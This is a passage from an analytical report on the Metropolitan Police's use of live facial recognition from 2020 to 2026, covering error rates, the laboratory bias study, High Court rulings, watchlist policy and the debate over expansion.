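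Errors recorded as correct alerts are unlikely to explain a large part of the difference. Nearly a thousand of the alerts recorded as correct in 2024–25 apparently led to arrests, where a mistaken identity would normally come to light. The Met also recorded at least some unchecked alerts as false, since the ten false alerts included four people whom officers never stopped. For all of the roughly 490 "missing" errors to be among the alerts recorded as correct, the false share would have to be about 26%, and nothing the campaigners describe suggests errors on that scale. The Met could settle the matter by publishing how many of its correct alerts ended in an identity check.

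A correct alert can also lead to a stop that finds nothing wrong. The watchlist may include people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom the police want to check rather than arrest. The Metropolitan Police said that officers at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The alerts for the other 27 were still correct on either measure of accuracy.

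## The Met's use of live facial recognition since 2020

The Met made live facial recognition an ordinary police tactic in January 2020, without the pause that Fussey and Murray had called for. It later rewrote its rules, mostly after people challenged them in court.

### The launch

The London Policing Ethics Panel had approved the Met's use of the technology in May 2019, subject to five conditions. The benefit to public safety had to outweigh any loss of public trust. The Met needed evidence that the software would not bring racial or gender bias into policing. Officers had to assess each deployment as necessary and proportionate, operators had to understand the risks, and the Met and the Mayor's policing office had to write strict guidelines. The Met could meet most of these conditions by drafting documents and training staff. Evidence on bias was harder to obtain, and the study the Met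 now relies on dates from 2023, three years after the launch.

Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner, oversaw how the police kept DNA and fingerprints. He warned about the Met's plans and thought Parliament should decide how the police use new biometric technology. He also complained that the force had wrongly claimed his support.

The Met first used live facial recognition operationally in Stratford on 11 February 2020. It used the technology at Oxford Circus later that month, before the pandemic kept most people off the streets.

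In August 2020, before the Met resumed using live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal overturned the South Wales ruling on which the Met had relied. As Holgate and Farbey later summarised the judgment, the court found two gaps in the Welsh force's rules. The rules did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist, since one category was "other persons where intelligence is required", and they set no criteria for where the cameras could go. The court also held that the force had never properly checked its software for racial or sex bias, as equality law required.

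The appeal judges sided with the police on one point. They considered the effect on a passer-by who was neither on the watchlist nor stopped to be negligible, and did not give it more weight because thousands of others had also walked past.

### From vans to lampposts

The Met started again in January 2022, and for more than a year it used LFR sparingly. The real growth came later.

| Period | Scale | Result |
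|---|---|---|
| Trials, 2016–2019 | 10 deployments, about 180,000 faces | 8 or 9 arrests |
| January 2022 to early May 2023 | 10 deployments | 19 alerts |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | Not stated | 453 alerts |
| 11 September 2024 to 10 May 2025 | 130 deployments, 1,707,194 faces | About 1,200 identifications (estimate) |
| Calendar year 2025 | Not stated | 1,130 arrests |
| Croydon pilot, six months | Over 470,000 people | 173 arrests |

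The figures for the 130 deployments come from Arturo Lonighi, a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces equality law. By his count, the Met was using LFR more than once every two days. The average watchlist had 15,537 images, over six times as many as the longest list in the trials. On average, officers identified about nine people at each deployment, or 0.06% of those on the list, while the rest were elsewhere or walked past unnoticed.

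The Met expanded its use of live facial recognition during a legal challenge to its policy, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. In Croydon, in south London, it replaced the van with cameras mounted on lampposts and similar structures. Officers monitored the cameras remotely while colleagues waited nearby to stop people. The pilot led to one arrest for about every 2,700 people who passed, according to the totals in SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The rate for all the Met's deployments in the year to September 2025 was slightly lower, at about one in 3,100. One of the people arrested in the pilot, a registered sex offender, went to prison for two years.

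In June 2026 the Met said it would put live facial recognition (LFR) cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In November it began a trial of handheld facial recognition with 100 officers. Officers using the handheld tool choose whom to scan, whereas LFR software checks everyone who passes. Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that officers could scan people's faces without their consent.

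### The laboratory study and the argument over bias

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had the National Physical Laboratory test their software, and the laboratory reported in March 2023. About 400 volunteers walked past police cameras during real deployments, and the laboratory ran the footage through the software afterwards. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised the volunteers 89% of the time. The false alert rate was one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000.

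At a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between men and women or between ethnic groups, for either missed people or false alerts. At lower thresholds, it found that the software falsely matched Black volunteers more often than others, a statistically significant difference. The choice of threshold therefore affects fairness as well as the total number of errors.

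The Met used a threshold of 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024, tried 0.62 for part of July and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. (The judges understood from the Met's evidence that the threshold had "always been 0.6 or more", which is true of operational use but not of the trials Fussey watched, which ran at 0.55.) The one-in-6,000 figure therefore doesn't reflect the Met's current threshold or the size of its lists, and the 89% is probably somewhat too high for the system as it now runs.

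Fussey renewed his criticism in August 2025, when the Met was citing the study as evidence that its system was free of bias. He objected that the finding rested on seven false matches, too few to show this. The laboratory had recorded no false matches at a threshold of 0.64. Lindsey Chiswick replied that the Met was reporting an independent laboratory's findings.

Her answer is true, but it does not address Fussey's objection. He was arguing that a test can fail to find a difference either because none exists or because it has too little data to detect one, not accusing the Met of inventing the result.

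A rough calculation supports him. If a third of the volunteers were Black and the software was twice as likely to match them falsely as anyone else, Black volunteers would account for about half of the false matches. With only seven false matches, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the imbalance only if at least five involved Black volunteers. That would happen about 23% of the time, so the study would usually miss a doubling of the risk.

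The system produced no false matches at a threshold of 0.64, which suggests a low overall error rate. With no errors to compare, this result can't show whether false matches are more common in some demographic groups than in others.

The Met's own results then gave its critics firmer evidence. Its system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, and eight of them were Black. The sample is small, as the Met said. But even if 40% of the people walking past had been Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance only about once in 80 times.

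Biased software and the make-up of the watchlist are both possible explanations. If Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, Black passers-by have more chances of being wrongly matched to someone on it, even if the software is equally accurate for every group. The Met could help distinguish between these explanations by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and of the crowds it scans.

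### What the High Court decided in 2026

Shaun Thompson, whom the system had mistaken for his brother, and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch sued the Met in May 2024. Within two weeks, the Met asked them to pause the case while it reviewed its policy. It accepted that parts of the policy were unclear and might seem to allow more than the Met intended. The Met published a new policy on 11 September 2024. Thompson settled his original claim for a payment, and he and Carlo challenged the new policy instead.

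The claimants lost on 21 April 2026. They accepted that the police have the power to use LFR, and argued only that the policy left officers so much freedom that it lacked the "quality of law" that human rights law demands. Holgate and Farbey disagreed. They found that the rules on why, where and against whom officers may use LFR worked together, and that officers also had to judge each deployment proportionate. They called this "a long way from Bridges", the South Wales case.

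Like the 2019 argument, part of the evidence was about what to divide by. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research who wrote reports for Thompson and Carlo, first estimated that the Met could place cameras in 85% of London. He lowered this to 62% after limiting his analysis to roads and paths. The Met estimated 7.6%. It did not count rivers, private buildings and other places where no camera could go, but it still seems to have divided by the whole area of London. The two sides also defined a crime hotspot differently. The Met put 25% of London in hotspots, while Utley first estimated 47%. His figure is plausible if an area can qualify through either a high crime rate or a fast-rising one, as the policy allows. The judges found his figures unhelpful because a policy can cover a large area and still be lawful.

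The ruling is narrower than the Met's celebration of it suggests. The judges said they were not concerned with the merits of LFR. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) confirms that the claim covered only the 2024 policy and that nobody challenged its proportionality or brought a case under the equality duty. Thompson and Carlo's barrister raised the risk of discrimination, but the judges thought the argument too thin to affect the outcome. They also declined to decide whether the Met was reusing the same watchlist in different places, or whether long lists make for effective policing.

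The judges also did not assess the 2023 laboratory study. Nobody showed them its text, and they relied on Chiswick's description of it. Thompson and Carlo did not dispute that description, so the judges never heard Fussey's objection about the seven false matches.

### The Essex concerns, one by one

The Met did not stop live trials, except during the pandemic. When it moved to operational use, people walking past the cameras were no longer subjects in an experiment, which removed one of the problems Fussey and Murray had identified. The move did not settle what happens to people who avoid the cameras. Carlo said in a witness statement that in February 2024 she saw an officer try to stop somebody who had covered their face. She said the officer agreed that covering one's face was legal but called it "suspicious activity". The judges excluded the statement as irrelevant to the legal question,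 without deciding whether it was accurate.

Fussey and Murray doubted that the common law was precise enough to justify the trials. The courts have since held that the police need no specific statute but do need detailed public rules. The South Wales rules failed that test on appeal in 2020, and the Met's 2024 rules passed it. No court has ruled on the Met's trials, or on the policy it used for more than four years after the launch. The 2020 ruling makes it quite likely that the trials would have failed, since their watchlist criteria had similar gaps.

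The 2024 policy also addresses the complaint that the Met had never properly considered less intrusive methods. The officer who authorises a deployment must now consider them each time, and must refuse authorisation if one would achieve the same aim. The 2026 case did not examine how seriously officers take this step.

Public guidance has improved a great deal. The College of Policing issued national guidance in 2022, and the Met publishes its policy and impact assessments. The Met normally has to announce deployments in advance and put up signs outside the area the cameras cover, although Carlo complained that the signs were inadequate. It reviews its documents every year and expected to publish new versions by March 2026.

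The policy replaces the trials' vague criterion of "wanted" with a list of groups who can be put on a watchlist. At a crime hotspot, these include people whom officers reasonably suspect of certain offences, people wanted by the courts and offenders under court orders. Officers must delete each watchlist within 24 hours, which should prevent some of the stops that out-of-date lists caused in the trials.

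The criteria are clearer but also broader. The Met had said it limited the final trials to violence-related offences, but it can now also put people on a hotspot list for theft, fraud, criminal damage and immigration offences. Three of the groups, including people wanted by the courts, need no connection to the camera location.

Fussey and Murray had criticised a "presumption to intervene". Officers must now consider whether factors such as poor lighting might have caused an alert, and they may not treat the alert alone as grounds for arrest, search or detention. Yet the policy keeps a milder form of the presumption, a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person after adjudicating the alert.

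Results suggest that officers are no better at catching the software's mistakes than they were in the trials. Between 1 January and 10 October 2025, officers approached the person in eight of the 12 false alerts. They rejected at most a third, whereas in the trials they rejected 16 of the 34 false or unconfirmed alerts. These numbers are small, and officers may have lost some people in the crowd. But officers may well have become more trusting, because they now rarely see the software make an error.

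The authorities have done least to address the concern about national debate. The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025, nearly six years after the launch, but in June 2026 campaigners were still waiting for Parliament to legislate. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that, when asked what mattered most in regulating police facial recognition, 53% of people named accuracy, 35% officer training and 33% safeguards against bias.

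The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has been auditing police forces. In August 2026 it urged them to improve how they govern the data (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*), and its audit of the Met followed in November. Audits can examine what officers do with people's data, while the High Court looked only at the written policy.

### Expansion or a pause

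Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's Commissioner, called the 2026 judgment an "important victory for public safety". He said LFR was removing "thousands of dangerous and wanted offenders" from the streets, according to the Metropolitan Police. He wants more LFR, along with AI analysis of ordinary CCTV footage, despite the Met's tight budget.

The arrests are the strongest part of his case. There are a thousand or more a year, compared with fewer than ten in total during the trials. It is still unknown how many of these people the police would have found anyway, or what else the officers could have achieved in the same time.

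Public support depends on what the technology is used for. In the Ethics Panel's 2019 survey, 57% of Londoners thought police use of LFR acceptable, rising to 83% for finding serious offenders. The Met can fairly cite the higher figure to defend a list of violent suspects, but that figure is weaker support for a list of 15,000 people that may include suspected shoplifters.

Critics want the Met to halt deployments until Parliament legislates. Big Brother Watch repeated the demand when the Met announced its West End plan, citing the risk of racial bias and the case of a man police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) quotes the complaint that police are "rushing ahead" without regulation. Not all critics want a permanent ban. Garbett, who used to work in the NHS, writes that she is not opposed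 to technology and that it can save lives.

The court's approval weakens the claim that the Met is acting without rules, but critics can still make the better argument that the Met wrote the rules itself and can change them. It has already extended its use of the technology from violent suspects to a much longer list of offences, and from cameras on vans to cameras on lampposts, without a vote in Parliament. A court would apply the same legal test to a future policy only if somebody had the money and patience to bring another case, and the last one took nearly two years.
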